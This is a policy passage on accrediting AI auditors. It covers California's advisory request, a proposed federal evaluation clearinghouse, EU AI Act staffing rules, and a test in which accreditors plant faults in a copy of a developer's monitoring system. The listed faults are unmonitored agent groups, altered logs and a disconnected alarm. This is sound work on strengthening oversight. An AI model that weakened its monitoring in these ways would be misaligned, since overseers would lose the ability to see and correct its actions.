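Governments could also set a minimum standard for evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on what should count as an adequate AI audit and whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators.

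The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, pay them from industry fees and assign them to audits. This would remove the developer's power to choose and pay its auditor, as the Gujarat trial did. The main weakness is that developers could opt out of the fees, and those with the most to hide would be the most likely to do so. According to the paper, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, which could be a problem for the clearinghouse itself.

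Accreditation is useful only if the accrediting body can recognise a good evaluator. The EU AI Act requires the authorities that oversee its assessment bodies to have enough staff competent in fields such as AI and law, but those authorities would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as everyone else.

A practical test would be easier to mark than a review of staff CVs. The accrediting body could build a copy of a developer's monitoring system, plant 20 faults in it and count how many each team found in a week. For example, it could leave one group of agents unmonitored, alter some logs and disconnect an alarm from the person meant to receive it. A team that found only six faults would not be ready to inspect a frontier developer, even if its qualifications were impressive. Repeating the test each year with new faults would show which teams had fallen behind.
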